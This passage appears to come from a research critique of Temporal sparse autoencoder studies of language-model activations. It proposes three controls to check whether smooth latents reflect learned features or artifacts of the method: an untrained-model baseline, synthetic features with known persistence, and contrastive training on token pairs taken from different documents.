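Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues applied their methods to an untrained model, which can also produce lasting signals. If an untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly, its output at token 400 is an average over 400 vectors, and the next token changes that average by only about 1/400. The average would still depend on the text's vocabulary, so a Temporal SAE might find smooth latents that seem to follow the text's subject. Only results that exceed this baseline would reflect something the model had learned.

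Synthetic data with known features would test whether a dictionary adds persistence that is not in the data. Researchers could generate activation vectors from three kinds of features that are equally frequent in the corpus: some that stay on for a whole sequence, some that return every eighth token, and some that occur at random. An accurate dictionary would show steady activity for the first kind and regular gaps for the second. Comparing the latents with the true features would show whether a contrastive loss had filled those gaps or merged several features into one smooth latent.

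A simpler control would be to train a Temporal SAE on pairs of tokens from different documents. This would keep the contrastive loss and the division of the dictionary but remove the information about which tokens come from the same document. Any advantage that remained would come from the form of the loss, not from the persistence of features in text. Bhalla and colleagues tried several other changes, such as pairing a token with an earlier one from the same text, but they did not try this control.
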